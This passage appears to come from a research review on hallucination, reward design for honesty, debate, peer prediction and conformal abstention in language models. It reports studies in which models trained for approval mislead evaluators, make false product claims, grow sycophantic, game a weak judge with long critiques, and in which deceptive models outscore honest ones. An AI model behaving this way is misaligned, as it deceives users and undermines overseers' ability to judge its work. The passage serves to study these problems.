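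The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it means that the model can't have learned anything that applies to new cases. A model that has learned to add can write a sum that appears nowhere in its training data and get it right. The framework also defines truth by the source, so a true statement that never appears in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

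Das and Srivastava tested whether the relationship holds when their assumptions fail, using very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model wrote something new, the more often human and AI judges decided that the text couldn't be a review. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because judging whether a text could be a review is very different from judging whether it is true. A model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by saying "I don't know" instead of inventing something, since that answer isn't new if it appears in the training data. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether statements are true may reduce hallucination even in a model that continues to innovate.

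The table sets out what each result assumes and what could change it.

| Result | Main assumptions | Does "I don't know" escape it? | Can an incentive change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate (Kalai and colleagues) | Error-free training text, and a model that matches its frequencies | Yes, if the model abstains more often than the text does | Yes, by rewarding abstention after pretraining |
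| Two-word models are wrong half the time (Kalai and colleagues) | The model must answer, and its design can't separate the cases | Yes, where the rules allow it | Only by allowing abstention; right answers need a better model |
| Singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | As in the first row, and facts that follow no pattern | Yes, at the cost of coverage | It can reduce errors but can't supply missing facts |
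| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | A truth defined to contradict the models, and no outside source of facts | Only if the model answers nothing outside its training data | No, except by stopping such answers |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | The model must answer yes or no about every program | Yes | Only by making abstention pay |
| Choosing between two models (Wu and colleagues) | Only true examples, and a fixed set of models | Yes, if the set includes a model that abstains | Yes, if the grader marks false statements |
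| Detecting hallucinations (Karbasi and colleagues) | Only correct examples | Not covered, since the result is about detectors | Yes, if it pays for labelled errors |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Only correct examples, and a rich collection of possible languages | Yes, at the cost of breadth | It can shift the balance but can't remove the conflict |
| New statements are mostly false (Das and Srivastava) | Few truths, and unseen statements all equally likely to be true | Yes, if the phrase is in the training data | Yes, by discouraging new statements or by giving feedback on their truth |

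## Can rewards secure honesty when the judge may be wrong or the answer is unknown?

Several remedies in the last section depend on a grader who can recognise a false statement. In the training experiments this was easy, because a checker compared each reply with a reference answer. Nobody has a reference answer for a summary of a long legal file or for a research plan. In such cases the reward has to come from a person or model who may misjudge the reply, or from comparing the replies of several models.

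### How a judge's mistakes weaken the penalty

The earlier example of a grader who passes half of all false answers is one case of a general rule. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with a smaller probability b. An answer that has a probability p of being right then wins acceptance with probability

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

On the scale where an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention t, answering pays when this probability exceeds the threshold t, which means

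p > (t − b)/(a − b).

With a = 0.95, b = 0.30 and t = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. A calibrated model that follows it could be wrong on up to 31% of the answers it gives, when the developer intended at most 25%. A developer who knows a and b can correct for this by raising t to 0.79, which raises the penalty from 3 points to about 3.7 and moves the cut-off back to 0.75.

The correction holds only while b stays the same. The cut-off falls ever faster as b rises:

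| Share of wrong answers the judge accepts (b) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for answering, with a = 0.95 and t = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0 |

Once b reaches t, the penalty no longer deters any guess. At b = 0.75, even a certainly false answer earns 0.75 on average, as much as an abstention, and an answer with any chance of being right earns more. A penalty of less than b/(1 − b) points has no effect on a model that maximises its score. If the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers, the penalty must exceed 9 points to deter any guess.

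The value of b can also rise during training, as the model learns to write wrong answers that are harder to recognise.

### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences between replies. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this training raised human approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering and by 14 on programming, but barely improved correctness. The evaluators had become more likely to accept wrong answers. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled them far less often, so inaccuracy in the reward caused much of the problem.

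In a later experiment, training a model for user satisfaction made it less honest. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B. The user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant was given about it. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and in 84.5% afterwards. Its admissions of uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

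Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. They concluded that the training had changed the model's reports more than these estimated beliefs. Better knowledge wouldn't have prevented this, because the reward favored a positive report whatever the facts were.

Approval by another model can have the same effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a smaller, weaker Google model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the approval and could not have told when to stop.

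*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens for one kind of error, agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the reply's reward and β sets how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. Suppose a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time before training, and endorsing it earns one point more than correcting it. After training, the model endorses it 40% of the time if β = 1 and 83% of the time if β = 3. A modest bias in the reward can therefore change behavior a lot. If correcting the user earned more, training would make the model more truthful.

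Rewards vary among agreeing replies and among corrections, so the comparison depends on the average of e^(βr) in each group. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make this average higher for agreement, even if corrections have the higher average reward. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement, and that behavior drifted as a result in every configuration they tried.

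People don't always prefer agreement, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human choices between replies and found only a weak overall preference for the more agreeable one. In two of the datasets people often favored agreement, but in the third they often chose against it. People commonly preferred agreement when the user was right, as a good judge should. A reward model trained on such data might still learn to reward agreement rather than accuracy, because if most of the users are right, "agree with the user" predicts people's choices nearly as well as "agree with the facts".

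Warning judges that a model is unreliable isn't enough, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants noticed that one assistant kept making mistakes, and rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. When it disagreed with them on the final question, they still switched to its answer 61% of the time. They may have been less sure of their own answers to that question, but a judge is most useful on such questions.

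### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Economists have long faced a similar problem with product reviews and other reports that nobody can check. Their answer, peer prediction, pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts what the others say.

For example, suppose two judges, A and B, each mark a series of answers as right or wrong. In fact, 90% of the answers are right. Each judge marks an answer correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

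The obvious scheme pays judges A and B whenever they agree. Suppose A thinks an answer is wrong. Since most answers are right, there is still a 69% chance that this one is right, and a 62% chance that B will say "right". A therefore earns more by saying "right" too. Both judges could also ignore the answers, say "right" every time and collect the full payment. This is an uninformative equilibrium, where neither judge can gain by changing strategy alone, but their reports contain no information about the answers.

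Peer prediction instead pays A for improving a forecast of B's report. Before A reports, the forecast is a 74% chance that B will say "right". If A says "right", it rises to 78%, and if A says "wrong", it falls to 62%. A's payment is

ln P(B's report, given A's report) − ln P(B's report).

When A thinks an answer is wrong and says so, A's payment averages +0.037. Saying "right" instead would earn an average of −0.036, because B says "wrong" more often than the forecast based on A's report. If both judges always say "right", the forecast chance of "right" is 100% with or without A's report, so both earn nothing. This uninformative equilibrium still exists, but honest judges earn more, an average of 0.013 per answer.

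Two judges who always reported the opposite of what they thought could earn just as much as honest judges if the forecaster knew they were doing this, because each report would predict the other equally well. The scheme also rewards an honest mistake as much as an honest insight if both predict the other judge's report equally well.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models. Several participant models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, acts as the forecaster. The expert first receives a few earlier questions with the answers that two of the participants gave. It then estimates the probability of the second participant's exact answer to a new question, once with the first participant's answer and once without it. The first participant's score is the logarithm of the probability estimated with its answer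 minus the logarithm of the probability estimated without it. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the scores. The experts can earn a log score for their forecasts, which rewards honest probabilities.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of private answers is. Honest answers and honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected reward. The proof is that garbling a private answer can't make it more informative about another model's answer, so it can't raise the expected reward.

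Models trained on different data won't have exactly the same prior. The second theorem allows different priors if they all come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, lying is then very likely to gain at most a small amount over honesty. Suppose that there are four possible answers, that no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and that priors differ by no more than the same factor. To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Even that 0.1 is larger than the 0.013 that the two judges earned for honesty.

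The experiments used far smaller groups, but some results were encouraging. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million weights. Rewards from an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion weights.

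Small experts did surprisingly well in other tests too. An expert with 360 million weights scored the honest version of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model above the deceptive version on 80% of questions. When that Qwen model served as the expert for a 7-billion-weight model, it did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so its forecast depends more on the answer it sees and is harmed more by a misleading one. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

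This is mostly evidence about deliberate deception, which the researchers had produced by instruction or training. The same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive, so there is little sign that it corrects honest mistakes. The correlation between the scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Higher scores therefore tended to go with lower accuracy in general knowledge, which is a serious weakness if the goal is to prevent errors such as invented birthdays.

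The theorems consider a single model departing from honesty, not several doing so together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models earned more than honest ones once they made up half of the group. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, but its results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive.

### Peer elicitation games

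Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, dispense with the forecaster. One model generates answers and several others, the discriminators, report whether each answer is right. The payment depends only on a table that counts how often two discriminators gave each combination of reports:

| | B says "right" | B says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
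| A says "right" | 2 | 0 |
| A says "wrong" | 0 | 2 |

The determinant of this table is the product of the two counts where A and B agree minus the product of the two where they disagree, here 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. The scheme splits a batch of answers into two halves, calculates a determinant for each, and multiplies the two determinants. If both halves produce this table, A earns 4 × 4 = 16. If A always says "right", the bottom row of each table contains only zeros, so both determinants are 0 and A earns nothing, however often B agrees.

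The theorem is stronger than the one for peer prediction with an expert. No strategy can earn a discriminator a higher reward than honesty, whatever the others do. Reversing every report would earn the same reward, though, because both determinants would change from 4 to −4 and their product would still be 16.

The theorem assumes that all the tasks in a batch are statistically alike and that a discriminator uses the same strategy on each. It also assumes that, once we know whether an answer is right, one discriminator's private judgment gives no further information about another's. Chen and colleagues consider this second assumption natural because the models process each answer separately. I think it is the weakest part of their argument, because models that work separately can still make the same mistake if they learned it from the same training data.

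In the experiment, three models, each with about 7 billion weights, adjusted their judgments over ten rounds of the game without being retrained. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| | Best single discriminator before | Majority vote before | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4 | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9 | 70.7 | 87.0 |
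| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 62.7 | 50.8 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 17.4 | 9.2 | 22.5 |

The improvement on MMLU and ARC-Challenge is substantial, even compared with the best single discriminator. After the game, all three discriminators scored between 85% and 86% on ARC-Challenge, though two of them had started below 60%. The researchers didn't test how much of the gain came from the determinant payment and how much from weak models moving towards stronger ones. On GPQA, the models stayed below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options.

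### Helping a weak judge with a debate

A developer can also give the judge more help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue about an answer and the judge rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the disagreement to a single step, and then to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can settle that question without understanding the rest of the code.

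The 2018 proposal included a theorem about a judge who can check only small steps. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, the judge will reach the right verdict on problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. For example, suppose the debate is about a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims of each one that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to attack. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has arisen in experiments with people as well as in theory.

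In the reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the second debater, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim and no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, earns points by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one claim in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong, so it earns almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

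At equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. This requires that the prover can answer every smaller question it raises, that the human judge is right about the smallest ones, and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. For example, a conclusion that two thirds of all studies support is fairly stable, because it still holds even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed. Its instability, ρ, is 4 on the paper's scale. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

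These conditions are demanding. The prover's ability to answer and the stability of the argument may each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. For a prover that is right at least 95% of the time, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is about 0.004% of questions. The protocol rejects unstable true arguments along with false ones, so the result protects against error but covers fewer true arguments.

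Prover-verifier games are simpler. A prover writes a solution, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues used such games in 2024 to train models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. This makes reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't directly reward a true conclusion. As with a single judge, the guarantee is limited by how well the verifier can reject false proofs.

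Experiments with debate show moderate benefits. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, without any training. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and another said whether it agreed. In three pairs, adding this critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often it rejected right ones. In the earlier example, a 10-point reduction in b, from 0.30 to 0.20, would raise the cut-off for answering from 0.69 to 0.73. The critic didn't help in the other two pairs. There, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked less after hearing from it. Further rounds of argument made no difference.

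Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse as training continued, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then collapsed. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

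The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long critiques. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, training through debate will probably teach models to fool the judge.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single advocate, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy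 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is a poor source of rewards. If such a judge made mistakes equally often on true and false answers, even an answer certain to be correct would earn only 0.576 on average, so at a threshold of t = 0.75 a model would do best never to answer. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, still below that threshold.

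### When models share their mistakes

Panels of models and peer payments work best when the models make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. On 160 of the questions, all 37 were wrong, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong option. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, since agreement among all 37 models is some evidence that they are right.

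The problem persists as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation r, the rate is

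p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges accept false claims 10% and 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' written verdicts, both accept it 2.1% of the time, about four times as often.

Choosing models from different developers has limited benefit. In one set of tests, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual models' error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate model from the same family may be a better partner than a less accurate one from another family. Adding more judges also has diminishing returns. Gorbett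 and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models carried only about as much independent information as two.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any reference answers. If two models both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share a mistake. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and one could show from contradictions alone that the rate was at least 11%. The check misses errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, as one would expect if they had learned the same falsehood from the same source.

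Peer prediction doesn't reliably remove such errors either. If most models have learned the wrong year for a treaty, a model that gives that year predicts their answers very well and earns a high reward. A model that knows the right year could in principle earn as much, because an expert can often guess which mistake others will make. But this works only if the expert has learned to infer the common mistake from the right answer. Replacing the expert with a better model doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a model that corrects another is subject to the same diagonal argument, as Mohsin and colleagues point out.

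Agreement is still worth something. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and each model accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. With the same correlation for mistakes on true and false claims, the formula gives:

| Who accepted the claim | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|
| One model | 10% |
| Two models, errors independent | 1.2% |
| Two models, correlation 0.26 | 3.9% |
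| Two models, correlation 0.36 | 4.8% |
| Two models, identical errors | 10% |

A second model's agreement cuts the error rate by half or somewhat more at the correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured. It would cut the rate by almost nine tenths if the models' errors were independent. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because when one model accepts a claim and the other rejects it, one of them must be wrong. A system that can't find out which one is wrong has a good reason to abstain.

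## When can a guarantee of reliability be given?

Guarantees get harder to give as the system has to answer more questions. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything can easily be guaranteed never to state a falsehood. Abstaining only when two models disagree would remove some errors, but nobody could guarantee how many would remain.

### Models that never hallucinate

Researchers have accidentally produced models that always abstain, such as the puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 points per error. That model was an ordinary transformer with no outside checker, so it is a counterexample to Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that every transformer must hallucinate.

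A model that answers only from a fixed table, and abstains on everything else, is a little more useful. Karpowicz remarks that nobody expects a database to hallucinate or to be creative. But the entries have to be true and up to date, and the program has to match each question to the right entry. Texas has its own Colorado River, so a program could answer a question about the more famous Colorado River with the entry for the Texas one, and be wrong even though the table contains no errors.

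These examples refute the claim that every language model must hallucinate. They don't refute claims about models that have to answer a certain share of questions, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives an exact one. Suppose a model would get a share μ of the questions wrong if it answered them all, and a developer wants at most a share α of its answers to be wrong. Even a perfect filter, which withholds only wrong answers, must then withhold at least

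(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. If the model is wrong on 40 questions in 100 and the target is 10%, this comes to a third. After the filter withholds 33 wrong answers, about 7 of the remaining 67 are still wrong.

Kotte measured μ for five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On a version of NaturalQuestions, they were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a filter would have to withhold at least 78% of their answers to reach a 10% error rate. On TriviaQA, they were wrong 44% of the time, and the minimum was 38%. Grading required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong were probably right but worded differently. Training a model to choose better which questions to answer can bring it closer to the minimum, but lowering the minimum requires the model to answer more questions correctly.

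### Calibrating a threshold on marked answers

Kotte's formula gives the amount a filter must withhold, but doesn't identify which answers to withhold. Conformal abstention uses a sample of marked answers to set a confidence threshold with a guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have the model answer each question several times and count how many of the other answers agree with the one it would give. This count is the confidence score, and any answer that scores below the threshold is replaced with "I don't know".

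Suppose a developer collects ten answers per question, so that scores run from 0 to 9, and has people mark the model's answers to 19 questions. This invented example shows the result of each possible threshold:

| Lowest score released | Answers released | Wrong answers released | (Wrong + 1)/20 | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 7 | 12 | 1 | 10% | 8% |
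| 6 | 14 | 2 | 15% | 14% |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 19 | 7 | 40% | 37% |

The developer wants at most 10% of all questions to get a wrong answer. The rule is to take the lowest threshold for which the fourth column is at most 10%. That threshold is 7, and with it the system answers about 12 questions in 19.

The added 1 stands for the next question, whose answer might be wrong. If that question were mixed in with the other 19, we could choose the lowest threshold that releases at most 2 wrong answers out of 20. When all 20 questions come from the same source, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is one of those 2 is at most 10%. The rule in the table always counts the next answer as wrong and released, so its threshold is never lower than the one chosen from all 20 questions, and the 10% limit still holds.

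The argument assumes nothing about the model's honesty or its rewards. It works for any model and any score, even a random one, though a random score would make the system withhold many more answers. Incentives can therefore improve coverage, by improving the model's answers or making the score more informative, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. Training the model further after calibration voids the guarantee, because the marked answers no longer come from the model in use.

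The size of the sample also restricts what a developer can promise. With 19 marked answers, the limit in the fourth column can't fall below 5%, and a 1% limit requires at least 99 marked answers.

### What "on average over similar questions" means

The proof assumes that the marked questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 questions is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same stream of user questions would satisfy this assumption.

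The 10% is also an average over all the samples of 19 that the developer might have drawn. A sample with unusually few errors can lead to a threshold that is too low. Taken alone, the guarantee implies only that the chance of a true error rate of 50% or more is at most one in five, since a higher chance would push the average above 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe methods whose guarantees hold with high probability for the particular sample drawn, but these need more data. At 95% confidence, a standard safety margin is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 marked answers and 28 points with 19.

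Finally, the average covers all the questions together, so the system could be wrong far more often on birthdays than on capitals. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), in 2024 Cherian and colleagues developed a method whose guarantee holds for separate groups of prompts.

### Limiting errors among the answers given

In the example, the system gives wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. But it answers only about 63% of them, so up to 16% of the answers users see could be wrong. Most users would rather have a limit on the error rate among the answers they see, which is harder to guarantee.

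The proof above works because a stricter threshold never releases more wrong answers. The error rate among released answers, however, can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the last column of the table, it falls from 14% to 8%, rises to 11% and then falls to 0%. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examine an earlier rule that picks the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the marked answers looks low enough, with a small allowance. They construct a case in which the rule's error rate exceeds its target even though all the questions come from the same source.

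Their repair starts from a cautious threshold that a separate set of marked answers has shown to be safe. The system may then release a limited number of answers beyond it, depending on how much room the threshold leaves below the target error rate. Suppose the threshold releases 40% of answers, 5% of those are wrong, and the target is 10%. The room is 0.40 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.02. With 1,000 marked answers, the search can then go at most 20 answers past the threshold, which raises coverage from 40% to about 42%. This guarantee again holds on average over samples.

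A developer can also fix the coverage and then work out how often the answers will be right, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. If a model is right on half of all questions, and the half it answers contains 80% of its right answers, then 0.8 × 0.5/0.5 = 80% of the answers it gives are right. Their bound uses this calculation with corrections for the size of the sample. The bound is less reliable when the sample is small, because it treats the share of right answers in the sample as the true share, which is correct only on average. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers given were right, so a guarantee can hold even when a quarter of the answers are wrong.

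### Deleting doubtful claims from a long reply

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, deletes individual claims instead of abstaining from the whole reply. In a biography with twenty claims, for example, it can drop one doubtful date and keep the other nineteen claims. A program splits the reply into claims, scores each one, and keeps only those that score above a cut-off.

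To calibrate it, the developer finds, for each marked reply, the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. For example, if a reply has four claims that score 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and only the third is false, the cut-off for that reply is 0.55. This removes every claim that scores 0.55 or less, including the true claim at 0.40.

Suppose nine marked replies need cut-offs of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.91. For an 80% guarantee, the formula in *Conformal Policy Control* takes the value in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.78. The cut-off that the next reply needs is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among these nine, so there is at least an 80% chance that 0.78 is high enough to leave only true claims in that reply. But in the reply with four claims, this cut-off would keep only the claim that scored 0.90, removing two true claims along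 with the false one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and gave the models a reference text for each. When they set a high target, the filter often deleted everything. An empty reply contains no false claims, so it counts as a success, as do the replies of the always-abstaining model. They therefore also measured how many replies were not empty, and whether what was left was enough to answer the question.

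Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored as well as large language models or better, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When the questions change

Thresholds that work on one kind of question can fail on another. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) has a model list the information it would need to answer a question and rate its confidence in each item. The model answers only if its average confidence is at least 0.90. In a test of eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 88%. They would have got about 31% of the declined questions wrong, so they chose which questions to decline better than at random. Still, most of the answers they withheld were right.

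A threshold of 0.90 doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy. About 10% of the answers given at that threshold were wrong, but lowering it to 0.50 raised the error rate only to 11.5%. On 300 search questions, with five of the models, 33% of the answers given at 0.90 were wrong. Şenol says that the threshold is not a calibrated probability and that the method doesn't guarantee correctness. The average confidence could still serve as the score in a conformal procedure, which would set the threshold using answers marked right or wrong.

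Even a properly calibrated threshold is only valid for questions like the ones used to set it. Moon's external threshold failed when it was moved from trivia to obscure facts, and Kotte found the same on a larger scale, with the error rate exceeding the target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another. Adjusting the threshold after every marked answer didn't help with these transfers, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the questions changed gradually. Kotte also built a monitor that is given the correct answer to every question and certifies the system only while the evidence supports it. It certified none of the 16 transfers, so it gave no false assurance.

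The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the claim filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to replies from a smaller model, the share of replies without false claims fell below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell below the target when they replaced some true claims in the replies with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left far more replies empty.

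Some methods don't need the questions to stay the same. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes one whose guarantee holds even if an adversary controls the conditions. Its error rate may exceed the target by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. But the system needs continual feedback about its answers, which a user who asks for a stranger's birthday usually can't provide.

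### Certifying support instead of truth

Guaranteeing only that an answer follows from given evidence requires no feedback about whether the answer is true. Karpowicz proves that whether an answer follows depends only on the answer and on everything one can derive from the evidence by the permitted steps of reasoning. If the answer makes a finite number of claims and a program can determine whether any given claim is derivable, the program can always determine whether the answer follows by checking its claims one by one.

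The second condition holds for a table of facts with a few simple rules. It fails if the rules can describe arbitrary computer programs, because of the halting problem. Even then, a checker can stop after a time limit and approve only the claims it has derived.

Two of Karpowicz's examples show that being supported by the documents is different from being true. In the first, a model receives documents about Australia's population and largest cities and replies that the capital is Canberra. That is true, but it isn't in the documents, so the checker correctly reports it as unsupported. In the second, a document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. If the model answers that water boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest, its answer is supported but false, because water boils there at about 70°C.

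A developer could reward support in training without knowing the right answers, because checking for support doesn't require them. This would discourage the model from inventing things such as court cases. It would also teach the model to repeat the mistake about boiling water and to leave out Canberra.

Most systems get their evidence by retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. Karpowicz discusses a cautious version that shows the user the original passages before a model summarises them. The user can check the summary against the passages, but the search may have missed something important, and the summary may still add a connection that isn't in them. Strict logic can also rarely settle whether an ordinary sentence follows from a passage, so in practice the checker is another fallible model.

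Error rates are still far from zero when models have documents to consult. The Llama model trained with a three-way reward in the TruthRL experiments was wrong on 19% of CRAG questions even with retrieved documents. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) filled models' inputs to the maximum length and varied the position of the relevant facts. ChatGPT-5-mini coped when the facts were spread evenly but did badly when most of them were near the middle. One model usually answered 30% to 60% of questions about stated facts correctly, but in two arrangements it correctly answered none of the questions that required an inference.

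Error rates are lower when inputs are short and the model is explicitly told to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a gate that makes a model abstain when the supplied evidence is inadequate. With the gate, three older OpenAI models had error rates of 0% to 4% on 50 questions, where an error meant answering when they should have abstained. For two of the models, the instruction alone had already reduced the rate to 0%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate reduced it from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question, and the remaining errors came from conflicting evidence. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee reliability, because a model with a true error rate of up to about 6% could still make no errors on 50 questions.

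### Proofs that a computer checks

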